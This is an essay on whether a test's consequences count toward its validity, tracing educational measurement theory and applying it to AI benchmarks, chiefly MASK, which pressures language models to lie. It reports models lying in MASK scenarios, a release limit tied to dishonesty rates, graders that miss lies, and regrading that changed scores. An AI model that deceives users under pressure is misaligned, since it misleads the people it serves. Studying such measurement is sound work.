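# Consequential validity and AI benchmarks: should the effects of using a test count in judging it?

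## What a benchmark score means and what makes a test valid

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for measuring and comparing AI systems. Consequential validity, a term from the much older field of educational measurement, is the common shorthand for the view that a test's validity covers the effects of interpreting and using its scores. On this view, anyone who judges a school exam has to consider how it affects schools. Measurement theorists have argued over this view for decades. It matters for AI because companies now act on benchmark scores much as schools and employers act on exam results.

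The AI company xAI released the chatbot model Grok 4.1 in November 2025. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which describes the model and its test results, reports, for example, a dishonesty rate of 0.49, or 49%, for the version that reasons before it answers. The rate comes from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to lie and checks whether it contradicts its own beliefs.

xAI did three things with this number. It trained toward a lower one: its engineers trained the model to be honest, and the company took the MASK rate as its sign that the training had worked. (The evidence for that is thin. The same card lists 43% for the older Grok 4, so the comparison may be with an untrained version of Grok 4.1 whose score xAI did not publish.)

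xAI also made release depend on the score. The risk framework that xAI (2025) had published in August required a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK for deployment. xAI used 1,000 questions, so 49% means about 490 lies, roughly ten below the limit of 500.

Finally, xAI offered the score as evidence of safety. Its framework lists MASK among the measures for "loss of control", the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. An early blog post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster caused by an AI system whose aims differ from its developers'.

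xAI (2025) repeated the limit in a December revision, but xAI (2026) dropped it from the framework that took effect on June 30, 2026, which mentions benchmarks only in general terms. The uses themselves are common, though. OpenAI warns in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that flawed benchmarks can distort deployment decisions, arguments for a model's safety and choices about what to research next.

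### How a benchmark is built and who uses it

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to measure honesty separately from accuracy, since a model can be wrong without lying. They argue that many earlier tests of "honesty" really counted correct answers. The team, from the research group Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected more than 1,500 scenarios and made 1,000 of them public. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six kinds of scenario. In one, the model's instructions contain private facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. Another asks the model to continue a half-written draft that contains falsehoods.

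The scoring rule has three steps. The tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie and records the answer. In a separate conversation, without the pressure, the tester finds out what the model believes. Then the tester compares the two. A question counts as a lie when the model has a consistent belief and its answer under pressure explicitly contradicts it. The total is a simple fraction:

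P(lie) = (questions on which the model contradicts a consistent belief) ÷ (all questions)

The honesty score is 1 − P(lie). A question on which the model has no consistent belief cannot count as a lie but stays in the denominator, so a model can score as more honest because it has fewer consistent beliefs. If two models each contradict half of the beliefs they hold, the one with consistent beliefs on every question has a P(lie) of 50%, while the one with consistent beliefs on only 60% of the questions has a P(lie) of 30%.

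Running the same procedure on several models and sorting the totals produces a ranking. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, a summary of the MASK benchmark, describes such a ranking of 30 models.

Different people often make a benchmark, run it and act on the result. Anyone with access to the dataset can run MASK using Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a program in a code collection from the UK government. Developers run it on their own models, sometimes after altering it. They also rebuild other people's benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes how the company had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems from an existing programming set, then kept 500. The customers, regulators and journalists who read the scores usually had no part in producing them.

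### Constructs, interpretations and uses

Honesty is a construct, a quality that people want a test to measure but can only infer from behavior. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as an attribute that a tester postulates in people and assumes their test performance reflects. Many of the qualities that AI benchmarks are meant to measure are also constructs; Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give "reasoning" as an example. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts these benchmarks with rulers and scales, which measure things that have a definite metric. It also cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that more than half used a contested definition of the construct or did not define it.

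An interpretation is a claim about what a score means. A use is the decision or purpose that the score serves. Grok 4.1's 49% supports several interpretations, each bolder than the last:

- On these 1,000 questions, the model contradicted its own beliefs about 490 times.
- The model lies about half the time when someone gives it a reason to.
- The model's tendency to deceive is low enough that people will keep control of it.

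Each claim needs its own support. The first is close to plain description. The second needs evidence that the questions fairly represent pressure to lie. The third needs a theory of how lying on a test relates to losing control of an AI system, and evidence for that theory.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. A tester who reports only this correlation has nothing further to defend. But a tester who says that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might equally measure academic ambition. In the example, scores on X also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They barely correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an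 unlikely explanation. As this evidence accumulates, it becomes reasonable to say that X measures anxiety.

All that evidence supports a statement about scores on X, but it doesn't make X valid for every use. Someone who wanted to use the same scores to pick airline pilots would need new evidence. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". "Is MASK valid?" is therefore an incomplete question, because MASK's scores may justify ranking models by honesty without justifying a decision to release one.

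Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, an American exam maker, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that a score depends on the test taker and the setting as well as on the questions. Like Cronbach and Meehl, he was writing about tests of people. With language models, the setting can be a line of text. In a post about *The MASK Benchmark*, its makers report that telling models to "always be honest" improved honesty by about 12%. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with the system prompt, or standing instructions, that it uses in its own products, so the 49% is less informative for a business that installs Grok with different instructions.

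Training raises a similar problem. Cronbach and Meehl argued that if coaching improves a pupil's thinking at school as well as the test score, the test still works as a measure of thinking, but if only the score rises, the test is a poor measure. Similarly, a fall in a model's MASK rate after honesty training is good news only if the model also lies less outside the test.

### Two faults that distort scores

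Messick names two ways a test can mismeasure its construct, and he thinks every test does both to some extent. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out important parts of the construct. A reading exam made up entirely of short stories has this fault if the school also uses the score to judge how well students read textbooks and newspapers.

MASK can also miss lies, because its grader checks the model's answer in each scenario against a single proposition. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models often lie about something else in the scenario, or deceive without contradicting that proposition. When its researchers had another language model read the whole exchange, that grader frequently found lies in answers that MASK had labeled honest. They add that this matters less for comparing models, which was MASK's original purpose.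 That seems right as long as the undercount is similar for every model, since the ranking would then stay the same. But a release limit of 1 in 2 depends on the actual rate of lying, and a model that MASK puts at 49% may well lie more often than that.

Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores also reflect something other than the construct. Messick distinguishes two kinds. Irrelevant difficulty makes some test takers score too low, as when a test of subject knowledge requires so much reading that weak readers miss questions whose answers they know. Irrelevant easiness makes some score too high, as when a reading test uses a passage that certain pupils already know well. Whether a source of variance is irrelevant again depends on how the score is interpreted. Messick notes that the reading load is not a fault if the score is supposed to predict success in a job that requires reading.

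SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models change real software and hidden tests check their code, has both irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness. OpenAI audited its 731 public tasks and estimates that about 30% are broken. The difficulty comes from hidden tests that require details missing from the instructions, so working code fails. The easiness comes from tests that barely check the feature, so unfinished code passes.

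The two errors do not simply cancel out. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* ranks Anthropic's Fable 5 first on SWE-Bench Pro with 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. A score of 80.3% must therefore include passes on broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the whole benchmark. A lax test, a lucky guess at an unstated requirement or a memory of the original fix could each explain such a pass. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

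Developers sometimes suspect that irrelevant variance explains an improvement in their own scores. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK, against 43% for Grok 4, and suggests that better instruction-following may be the reason. Following instructions is a different quality from honesty. xAI also found that better instruction-following left the model more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse. In that test, Grok 4.20 broke the rules 32% of the time, twice Grok 4's rate.

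People often disagree about what is irrelevant to the quality being tested. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI regraded MASK so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying, and reported a dishonesty rate of 0.67%. (The rate for the next model was 1.90%, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.) The company gives no figure for Grok 4.5 under the original rule, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 27% came from the new model and how much from the new grading. If role-play isn't lying, the old grading made honest models look dishonest, and the new grading corrects that. But a user who believes what the character says may still be deceived. Cronbach and Meehl anticipated this kind of disagreement in their example of "aggressiveness". If one researcher takes the word to mean open assault and another includes suppressed hostility, evidence that convinces one that a test works will convince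 the other that it doesn't.

### Five sources of evidence

The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish, lists five sources of evidence for an interpretation of a test score.

- Evidence from test content concerns how well the tasks cover the construct, which is usually a matter for expert judgment.
- Evidence from response processes concerns how test takers arrive at their answers, for instance whether they reason through a math problem or apply a memorized recipe.
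- Evidence from internal structure concerns whether the parts of the test relate to each other as the theory of the construct predicts.
- Evidence from relations to other variables concerns whether scores agree with other measures of the same quality, differ from measures of other qualities, and predict what they should.
- Evidence from the consequences of testing concerns whether using the scores brings the benefits that people expected, and what else it brings.

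Evidence about consequences is the disputed kind. Messick counted it toward validity, but other theorists would leave it out. MASK shows why the disagreement is hard to settle just by defining validity. Suppose a developer trains a model until its dishonesty rate on MASK falls, but the model still lies in ways MASK does not check. One could fault the developer and not the benchmark, or argue that a measure of honesty that stops working once people train toward it was weak to begin with.

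## Should a test's consequences count towards its validity?

Suppose a company releases the model in the MASK example because of its low dishonesty rate, and the model then deceives customers. For Messick, whether this harm counts against the validity of the score would depend on its cause. If MASK missed the kinds of lie that the model told customers, the harm counts against the score's validity as a measure of honesty. If MASK was accurate and the company tolerated too much lying, the harm comes from the company's policy and the score is as valid as before.

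Many readers thought Messick wanted something more sweeping. His 1989 definition made validity an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on scores. Most of the later argument is about the actions.

### Messick's four cells

Ten years before that definition, Messick (1979), in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, separated the scientific question of whether a test is an adequate measure from the ethical question of whether to use it for some purpose, which testers answer by weighing the likely social consequences.

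In 1989 he joined the two in a table. The columns separate interpreting scores from using them, and the rows separate two grounds for doing either: evidence, and consequences. Messick gave this version in 1995:

| | Interpreting scores | Using scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Construct validity | Construct validity, plus relevance and utility |
| **Consequences** | Construct validity, plus value implications | Construct validity, relevance, utility and value implications, plus social consequences |

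The Gesell School Readiness Screening Test, an American test of whether children are ready for school, shows what goes into each cell. Its developers claimed that it measured "developmental maturity" and that low scorers should wait until they had matured biologically. *Evaluating Test Validity* (Shepard, 1993) examined both claims.

The top left cell is about what the scores mean. One study found that Gesell scores correlated at 0.64 with a set of tasks designed to show a child's stage of development, but also at 0.61 with an intelligence test. If maturity and intelligence are different qualities, the gap between the two correlations should be wider.

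Using the scores to hold children back takes more evidence, which belongs in the top right cell. Messick wanted testers to show that the scores are relevant to the purpose and that testing has utility, meaning that its benefits are worth its costs. For the Gesell test, they would have to show that low scorers who wait a year do better in kindergarten than they would have done without waiting. A correlation between scores and later schoolwork doesn't show that.

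The bottom left cell covers the values that come with an interpretation, often through the name of the construct. Messick gave the example of a behavior that one tester labels "flexibility versus rigidity" and another labels "confusion versus consistency". The name "developmental maturity" suggests a biological trait, so parents and teachers find it reasonable to wait. Shepard points out that once people notice the test resembles an IQ test, they wonder what the child has had a chance to learn and whether teaching would help more than waiting.

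The last cell holds the social consequences of using the test, both actual and foreseeable. Messick admitted that forecasting is hard, but thought it helped testers know where to look for side effects. For school readiness tests, Shepard cites studies that found no academic benefit from the extra year and some emotional harm.

That finding could equally go under utility, and Messick conceded that his cells overlap. He put construct validity in all four because he did not want anyone to treat consequences as a separate type of validity. He thought a test's effects help to show what its scores mean. He borrowed Cronbach and Meehl's idea of a "nomological network", the relations that a theory predicts between a construct and what people can observe. If a school says that the Gesell test picks out children who will gain from waiting, it is predicting that those children will gain. If they don't,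 something is wrong with the theory, the test or the extra year.

### The limiting rule

According to Messick, harm from the use of a test counts against validity if it comes from construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance, so the tester has to find out what caused it. Harm that comes from accurately describing real differences between people is a problem of social policy. In *Test Validity* (1998), where Messick took up the controversy over consequences as evidence, he also said that harm from misusing a test does not count against validity.

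A girl might score low on the Gesell test because nobody has read to her at home, and her school might then hold her back as immature. The score is supposed to reflect maturity, but her lack of practice lowered it, so the wasted year counts against the test. If she really is immature but the extra-year class teaches her nothing, the year is wasted because of the school's bad policy and doesn't count against the test, since her score was correct.

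These two cases can be hard to tell apart in practice. A study that compares children who waited with children who didn't can show that the whole arrangement failed, but, as Shepard admits about studies of this kind, it can't easily show whether the diagnosis or the class caused the failure. Anyone who wants to apply Messick's rule therefore needs further evidence about the test itself.

The result of applying the rule also depends on how people describe the score. Across 685 colleges, scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, had an average correlation of 0.42 with first-year grades, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation in grades. If motivation and study habits explain some of the rest, a college that ranks applicants by SAT score alone will turn away some who would have done well. If the score means "skill in verbal and mathematical reasoning", the test may be perfectly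 accurate, and those rejections are a matter of admissions policy. If it means "likely to succeed in college", the test leaves out motivation, and the same rejections count against its validity.

A test maker could exploit this by describing the test modestly and leaving customers to make the stronger claims, but those claims still need support. Newton and Shaw (2015), in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word ‘validity’*, explain the traditional view that when a decision requires a certain interpretation of a score, that interpretation is the one to validate, whatever the test's designers intended. Messick's rule works fairly well if testers apply it to that interpretation rather than the one the test maker advertises.

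### What a test does in the system

Shepard accepts most of what Messick said about validity, but in *Evaluating test validity* (2016) she calls his table a mistake because its rows and columns made it easy to separate things he wanted to keep together. In her earlier paper, she also makes the practical objection that the table starts with the meaning of scores and adds consequences at the end, so a typical investigation never gets to them.

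In 1993 she proposed that investigators start with the claims people make for a testing practice, collect the arguments for and against those claims, and find out what the test does "in the system", good or bad, besides what its supporters say it does. She compared the older idea of validity to a rule that medicine labels must be truthful, and the newer idea to drug approval, where a company has to study both the intended effects and the side effects before it can sell the product.

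For example, a scientist might use a test for learning disabilities to study whether dyslexia runs in families, while a school might use it to send children to a separate room for extra help. Under Messick's scheme, both would start from the same theory of the construct, and the school would add to it. Shepard wants the school to start with the questions that matter for its decision, such as whether the extra help works and what the children miss in their regular class. No school has the resources to study everything, and evidence that dyslexia is heritable would contribute very little to its decision.

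This can lead Shepard to call a test invalid when it would seem valid under Messick's rule. In 1982 a US National Research Council panel that studied why minority children and boys were overrepresented in special education classes concluded that an assessment has to lead to teaching that helps the child. On Shepard's account, even a good measure of reading comprehension could not be valid for placing children if the placements did not help them.

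Messick was one of the panel's three leaders, so he presumably saw no contradiction. The most likely explanation is that a placement test that brings no benefit fails on utility, the top right cell of his table, however accurate it is, so the limiting rule never applies. If that is right, he and Shepard agree about benefits that fail to appear. They differ over the side effects of an accurate test, which Messick treats as a matter for policy and Shepard as part of the study of the test's validity.

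She does exclude some things from validity, such as a test's price and whether a school district can afford enough computers to give it. But if pupils write badly because they don't know how to use the computer, that is a validity problem. She also excludes choices that are purely about values, such as whether every pupil should follow an academic curriculum.

Shepard also uses court cases to support her argument. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to choose workers for better jobs. The tests excluded Black workers disproportionately, and the company had no evidence that the tests were related to the work. A year later, in *Larry P. v. Riles*, a court in California stopped schools from using IQ tests to put Black children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded", where they learned social skills and grooming more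 than academic subjects. Shepard thinks it would be a bait-and-switch to give "valid" a narrower meaning now, since testing experts taught judges and the public to rely on the word.

*Griggs* supports only part of her case. The unequal effect gave the court a reason to demand evidence, but what was missing was evidence of an ordinary link between test scores and job performance. Someone could insist on evidence of that link, and insist that use matters, without counting the unequal effect itself as evidence about validity.

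### The case for keeping consequences out

The dispute peaked in 1997, when the journal *Educational Measurement: Issues and Practice* printed four papers on it in one issue. Shepard and Robert Linn argued for including consequences, and James Popham and William Mehrens argued against. Popham, whose paper was subtitled "Right concern – wrong concept", agreed that people should study the effects of tests, but thought that including them in validity would make a concept teachers already struggled with even harder to understand. Mehrens, as quoted by Newton and Shaw, wrote that "If validity is everything, then validity is nothing." He worried that the word would lose its use as a sign of good measurement.

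In Mehrens's best-known example, a man has a high reading on a blood test for PSA, a protein that doctors use as a sign of prostate cancer. Mehrens wrote that whether the reading accurately indicates cancer is a separate question from what happens to the man after treatment. Surgery may leave him worse off, but that does not change whether he had a tumor.

This is correct as far as it goes, but the example is a convenient one, because a doctor can check for cancer with a biopsy, which does not depend on what anyone does about the test result. No comparable check exists for developmental maturity or honesty, so testers have to use indirect evidence, and the effects of acting on a score may be some of the best they have. Even with prostate cancer, whether consequences count depends on how doctors interpret the score. Some of these tumors grow so slowly that they never cause harm. If doctors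 take a high PSA to mean "this man has a cancer that needs treatment", then what happens to treated and untreated men is evidence about whether they are right.

*Consequences Validity Evidence* (2025) answers with another medical test, the mammogram. It reports that most experts think annual mammograms benefit women aged 50 to 74, despite the false alarms. Some guidelines advise against automatic screening for younger women, who get more false alarms, and for older women, who may die of something else before breast cancer would kill them. For an older woman, a scan can find a real tumor and still not help her. So someone has to judge the whole screening program, as they would a treatment. Mehrens could agree with all of that and still call it a judgment about screening, separate from the accuracy of the scan.

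Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, narrowed validity much further. They call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A bathroom scale is valid by this definition because heavier people get higher readings. It is valid even if it always reads five kilograms too high, because the definition allows bias. How people use the readings does not affect the scale's validity. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2017) also treat the meaning of validity and the ethics of using scores as separate questions.

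Shepard objects that this definition works only if the attribute explains all the variation in scores. Practice on similar questions, for example, might also raise scores on an intelligence test. The objection seems too strong, because the definition requires only that the attribute be one cause of the scores. Borsboom and his colleagues could say that the test is valid but biased by practice.

But that reply shows how little we learn from knowing that a test is valid in this sense. MASK would qualify if honesty is a real attribute of models and has some influence on their scores. The first condition is demanding, since "honesty" might be just a name for several unrelated habits. Even if MASK met both conditions, a company setting a release limit would still not know whether the true rate of lying was close to the MASK rate or double it.

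Orton (1998) gives a philosophical argument for separation in *Samuel Messick's Consequential Validity*. Physicists understand electrons well, but electrocuting a prisoner raises a moral problem that physics can't settle. Praising schoolchildren is morally uncontroversial, but its effect on their test scores is a hard scientific question. Orton concludes that moral and technical confusion call for different kinds of evidence. Unlike Shepard, he likes Messick's table because he thinks it helps testers keep the two apart.

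Shepard replies to such arguments that values enter at every step of the science, because testers choose what to call a construct, who reviews the questions and which differences between groups to remove. That is true, but it doesn't make every question a moral one. Whether a remedial class helped its pupils is a factual question, even if people disagree about how much help would make the class worthwhile. Orton's distinction therefore doesn't make a test's consequences a purely moral matter, since finding out what the test did is a scientific task and only the judgment of whether it was worth it belongs to ethics.

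### Can the two kinds of evidence be combined?

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016), Cizek turned Mehrens's distinction into a procedure. He calls the work of answering "What do these scores mean?" validation, and the work of answering "Should these test scores be used for X?" justification of use. Of the five sources of evidence in the *Standards*, he keeps four for validation and moves consequences to justification.

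One of Cizek's examples is a biology exam at the end of a high school course. Experts can check whether the questions match the curriculum. A good match supports the claim that scores reflect knowledge of biology, but it does not show that the school should withhold diplomas from pupils who fail. Likewise, evidence that the diploma rule reduces dropout would not show whether the questions match the curriculum. Cizek wants testers to establish what scores mean first. They would then justify each use with methods from program evaluation (the study of whether public programs work), such as cost-benefit analysis and consultation with the people affected.

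Few people would deny that the questions differ, but Cizek goes further and says that the two kinds of evidence "cannot be combined". He argues that strength in one never makes up for weakness in the other, and that nobody has ever produced the single overall judgment that Messick described.

The first argument doesn't establish the conclusion. Even when requirements can't make up for each other, people often combine them by insisting on all of them. A driver needs both good eyesight and knowledge of the rules, and an examiner can still reach one decision about the license. The part that Cizek calls validation also combines such requirements. A perfect match between questions and curriculum can't make up for pupils having seen the answers in advance.

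Shepard replies to the second argument that Cizek should look for a program of research rather than a single publication. She points to the panel on special education and another on the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test used to refer job seekers to employers. She also concedes that complete examples are scarce. Cizek has shown that the job is hard and seldom finished, but not that it's impossible.

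Her other reply is that testers can't settle what scores mean without knowing how the scores will be used. For example, an exam checked against the curriculum could match a state's old standards but not the ones it has just adopted. A district that wants to measure its progress should compare the exam with the new standards, but a district deciding who graduates should compare it with the old ones, because those are what the pupils studied.

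### The golf ball example

Cizek himself describes a case, from the industrial psychologist Robert Guion, in which consequences expose a fault in a test. Men and women pack golf balls into cartons from an assembly line, and a tester scores their speed. The line is very close to the packers, so the men, who have longer arms on average, are too cramped to move quickly, and more men than women fail.

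Cizek points out that it is still accurate to infer that the women packed faster under these conditions. But it is a mistake to read the score as packing speed in general, because it also reflects arm length, a clear case of construct-irrelevant variance. He accepts that the men's failure rate helped to reveal this. His own procedure sometimes lets information from a test's use help determine what its scores mean. He calls such cases rare, but even rare cases refute the claim that the two kinds of evidence can never be combined.

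The failure rate alone does not prove the fault, because the men might be slower packers. But it gives the tester a reason to move the line back and run the test again. If the gap closes, arm length was the cause. This fits Messick's limiting rule, under which a bad effect matters to validity once someone has traced it to a fault.

Someone who sides with Cizek could also deny that the failure rate is a consequence, because it is just the scores sorted by sex, and the tester could have sorted them before any factory used the test. That is fair for this example, but suppose a factory hired the fastest packers, later moved its line back and found that they were no faster than anyone else. It would have discovered the same fault through a real consequence of using the test.

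The case is hardest if the factory never moves the line. The score then predicts quite accurately who will pack fastest there, so by Messick's rule nothing is wrong with the test for that purpose. Yet men lose jobs because of a distance that the factory could change in an afternoon. Shepard cites Cronbach's similar argument that a hiring test may be unfair even though it predicts well, if a little training would let low scorers catch up. She counts this as part of validity. Cizek would say that the scores are fine but their use is not justified. Both would advise the factory to consider moving the line.

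### Positions in between

Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, argues that the answer depends on what people claim for a test. His example is an algebra test that a college uses to send students either to calculus or to a remedial course. The college has to assume that the remedial course teaches the skills students need and that strong students would gain little from it, since otherwise everyone should take it. Both assumptions are about the effects of placement, so evidence of consequences is essential. Someone who claimed only that the scores show skill in algebra would not need to make either assumption.

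Kane's approach accepts Cizek's sound point but not his conclusion. Shepard notes that in the algebra example, no number of studies showing that the test covers the right skills could make up for a remedial course that doesn't work. The evidence still belongs to one argument, which fails if any necessary part fails. Kane also argues for keeping uses under the heading of validity because people who hear that a test measures well may conclude that it is all right to use it.

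In 2007, Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen proposed reserving "validity" mainly for what testers can learn from the test itself, such as its content, its reliability and the thinking it requires. Testers would still evaluate its usefulness, its impact and its relations with other measures, but under separate names. Excluding relations with other measures makes their version of validity narrower than Cizek's. A test maker could establish this kind of validity before anyone uses the scores. But a test could also count as valid while disagreeing with every other measure of the same quality, which Cronbach and Meehl would have taken as a serious sign that something was wrong.

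### What depends on the word

A school might use an accurate intelligence test to put children in classes where they learn little. Nobody defends the placement, but theorists would describe the problem differently. Shepard would call the test invalid for placement, while Messick would say it lacks utility. Cizek would call the scores valid but their use unjustified. Borsboom and his colleagues would call the test valid and treat the placement as an ethical question.

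This is why Newton and Shaw think the dispute is mostly about a label. They find that both camps defend their definitions by pointing to the consequences of using the word "validity" their way. Kane fears that people will take good measurement as permission to use a test, while Mehrens feared that they would reject an accurate measure because of a bad decision based on it. Newton and Shaw even consider giving up the word, and mention a 510-page textbook on language testing whose index has no entry for "validity".

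Cronbach had already written in 1988 that people might prefer to leave consequences out of the meaning of validation, "but you cannot deny the obligation" to examine them. Messick found this too weak, and asked what the obligation could rest on if not on validity, the one thing that everybody in testing agrees they must establish. That is unconvincing as an ethical argument, because people have a duty to avoid harming others whatever their profession calls it. It is more plausible that testers would neglect consequences if these didn't count towards validity. Pamela Moss, who had once kept consequences out of her definition of validity, later included them because she feared that people would otherwise take them less seriously.

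Still, part of the disagreement affects the order in which testers work. Cizek would have them study what scores mean first and mostly turn to the test's use later, while Shepard would have them choose studies based on that use. If money runs out halfway, a tester following Cizek may understand the scores well but know very little about whether anyone should act on them.

The definition of validity also affects what a company can say. Under Cizek's definition, a company could truthfully advertise a "validated" test without any evidence that it is fit for the customer's purpose. The 2014 *Standards* rule this out because they define validity in terms of interpretations for proposed uses. The previous edition made it a "fundamental purpose of validation" to find out whether the expected benefits appear, as quoted in training slides from NAGB, the board that oversees a national assessment of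 American pupils. Buyers who don't follow the theoretical debate will probably assume the broader meaning. The word also matters outside schools. Larroulet Philippi (2020) notes that whether people consider a happiness questionnaire valid has implications for public policy.

No definition settles who should do the work. Newton and Shaw observe that even the broadest one leaves this open, and that its supporters often want to share the responsibility widely. This gap matters a good deal for AI benchmarks. The makers of MASK could not control where xAI set its release limit, but they were well placed to say whether their evidence supported using the score as a limit at all.

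## How the consequences of a test are studied, and what education has found

American states test nearly all their pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8. Under No Child Left Behind, a federal law that took effect in 2002, schools faced penalties that grew harsher the longer their pupils' scores stayed too low. Lawmakers wanted the tests to change what teachers and principals did, so anyone judging the policy had to look at its effects.

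The advice of Messick, Shepard and the 2014 *Standards* on studying such effects can be summarized in five steps. First, the investigator writes down what people will do with the scores and how that should help. Measurement specialists call this a theory of action. For the state tests, the theory might be that low scores reveal bad teaching, that the threat of penalties makes schools teach better, and that pupils then learn more. Studying the test itself can support only the first of these claims.

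Writing the theory down can expose unsupported claims. The Center for Assessment, an American testing organization, gives the example of "through-year" tests in *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* (2022). Pupils take these tests at several points in the year instead of once at the end. Nearly all these programs claim that the results help teachers improve their lessons, but the Center had not seen the evidence or arguments that many of the claims require.

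The investigator then lists foreseeable side effects, based on the effects of similar tests elsewhere. Teachers may neglect subjects that the test leaves out, and bad marks may put pupils off a course. Some side effects are missed opportunities. A state that has computers grade essays may get more consistent grades, but its teachers miss whatever they would have gained from learning to grade more consistently.

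The next step is to compare the test with other ways of reaching the same goal. Messick advised testers to include the option of not testing at all. This comparison can change the verdict on a test that looks bad on its own, as with teacher evaluation. Welner, in *Consequential Validity and the Transformation of Tests*, reports that four states treated pupils' achievement as an important criterion for judging teachers in 2009, and 20 required it to be a significant factor in 2012. He objects that differences between teachers explain less than 20% of the variation in pupils' scores. That is a serious weakness, but the usual alternative was a classroom visit by an administrator, which critics called subjective and uneven. A state choosing between the two needs to know which misjudges fewer teachers, or whether they work better together.

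Once the test is in use, the investigator observes what happens. *On Consequential Validity*, an editorial in a psychological assessment journal, describes a hypothetical consultant who builds a hiring system on tests that predict job performance well. A year later, the consultant finds that managers are making much worse hiring decisions than they should have been able to make with the tests, perhaps because they misread the score reports or ignored them. The consultant could not have learned this from the test scores alone.

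The last step is to apply Messick's limiting rule by tracing each bad effect to a fault in the test or in the policy around it. If a personality test offends applicants because it seems to invade their privacy, the employer may drop it, but its scores may still predict who will work well.

### Kane's chain of claims

Kane, who gave the example of the algebra placement test, arranges the same work as a chain of claims that he calls an interpretation and use argument. For a state mathematics test, the chain might look like this:

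1. **Scoring:** the state marked the pupil's answers correctly and consistently.
2. **Generalization:** the pupil would do about as well on another set of questions of the same kind.
3. **Extrapolation:** a pupil who does well on such questions knows the mathematics that the state wants schools to teach.
4. **Decision:** penalizing schools with low scores leads pupils to learn more, and the benefit outweighs the side effects.

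The claims come from the theory of action. Studying side effects and alternatives mostly tests the claim about the decision, and tracing a bad effect means finding which claim was false.

The chain of claims runs from the pupil's answers to the state's decision, but acting on that decision can make an earlier claim false. Teachers who fear a penalty may drill their pupils on the kinds of question that come up every year. High scores then no longer show that pupils know the rest of the mathematics, even if they did when the test was new. This complicates Cizek's advice to establish what scores mean before studying their use, because a tester who follows it will have to check the meaning again later.

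According to the Center for Assessment, Kane accepts that evaluators will mostly look for confirming evidence while a testing program is new, but expects them to become more critical as it matures and evidence about consequences comes in. The Center also warns that a full version of his argument, with a warrant, backing and qualifiers for each claim, can become so complicated that people never start the studies. It prefers Shepard's plain questions about what a test is claimed to do and what else it does, but admits that they don't make clear which studies should come first.

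### Whose job it is

The 2014 *Standards* give essentially the same rule as Messick. When the use of a test has unintended consequences, they call for an attempt to find out whether those consequences came from construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance.

The *Standards* divide the work between developers and users. Developers must supply evidence for the uses they intend and warn against misuses that past experience suggests are likely. A user who finds a new use for the scores must justify it. People who promote a test for an indirect benefit, such as motivating pupils, need evidence of that benefit. Whoever decides to use a test must make sure that someone evaluates its unintended consequences.

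If a school district uses a readiness test to keep low scorers out of kindergarten, for example, the developer has to show that the test measures the skills children need there, and the district has to evaluate the policy.

This division is reasonable in principle, because the district can see what happens to the children and the developer usually can't. But it leaves the district to investigate its own decision. The rule about tracing consequences also applies only after someone has noticed them, so a district that never looks will have nothing to trace. And a developer may know how customers are using its test. When the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), one of the three associations behind the *Standards*, asked its members what to change, two of them called it unethical to sell a test knowing that buyers will use it for unintended purposes.

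*Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey that NCME ran in early 2023. Only 69 members sent usable answers, about 4% of those invited, so the results are weak evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks. Respondents raised artificial intelligence as a new topic in 24 comments, mostly about using it to write and score tests for people. They also suggested more emphasis on evidence of consequences, and guidance on how much validation is enough.

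The revision is still under way. AERA, the American Educational Research Association, scheduled sessions at its 2026 meeting to describe the committee's work and invite comments. One covered major changes proposed for the chapters on applications, including the use of tests to hold schools accountable. The committee for the current edition first met in 2009, five years before publication.

### Checking gains with a second test

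State scores can rise because pupils know more, or because they have become better at one particular test. Score inflation is a rise in scores larger than the rise in what pupils know. Researchers look for it with a second test that teachers have little reason to prepare for, usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Every two years, NAEP tests about 1,750 pupils in each state, grade and subject, and no school faces a penalty for its results. If pupils have really learned more mathematics, their scores should rise on both tests. The estimate of inflation is a subtraction:

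possible inflation = (gain on the state test) − (gain on the national test)

Researchers express both gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread, because the two tests use different scales.

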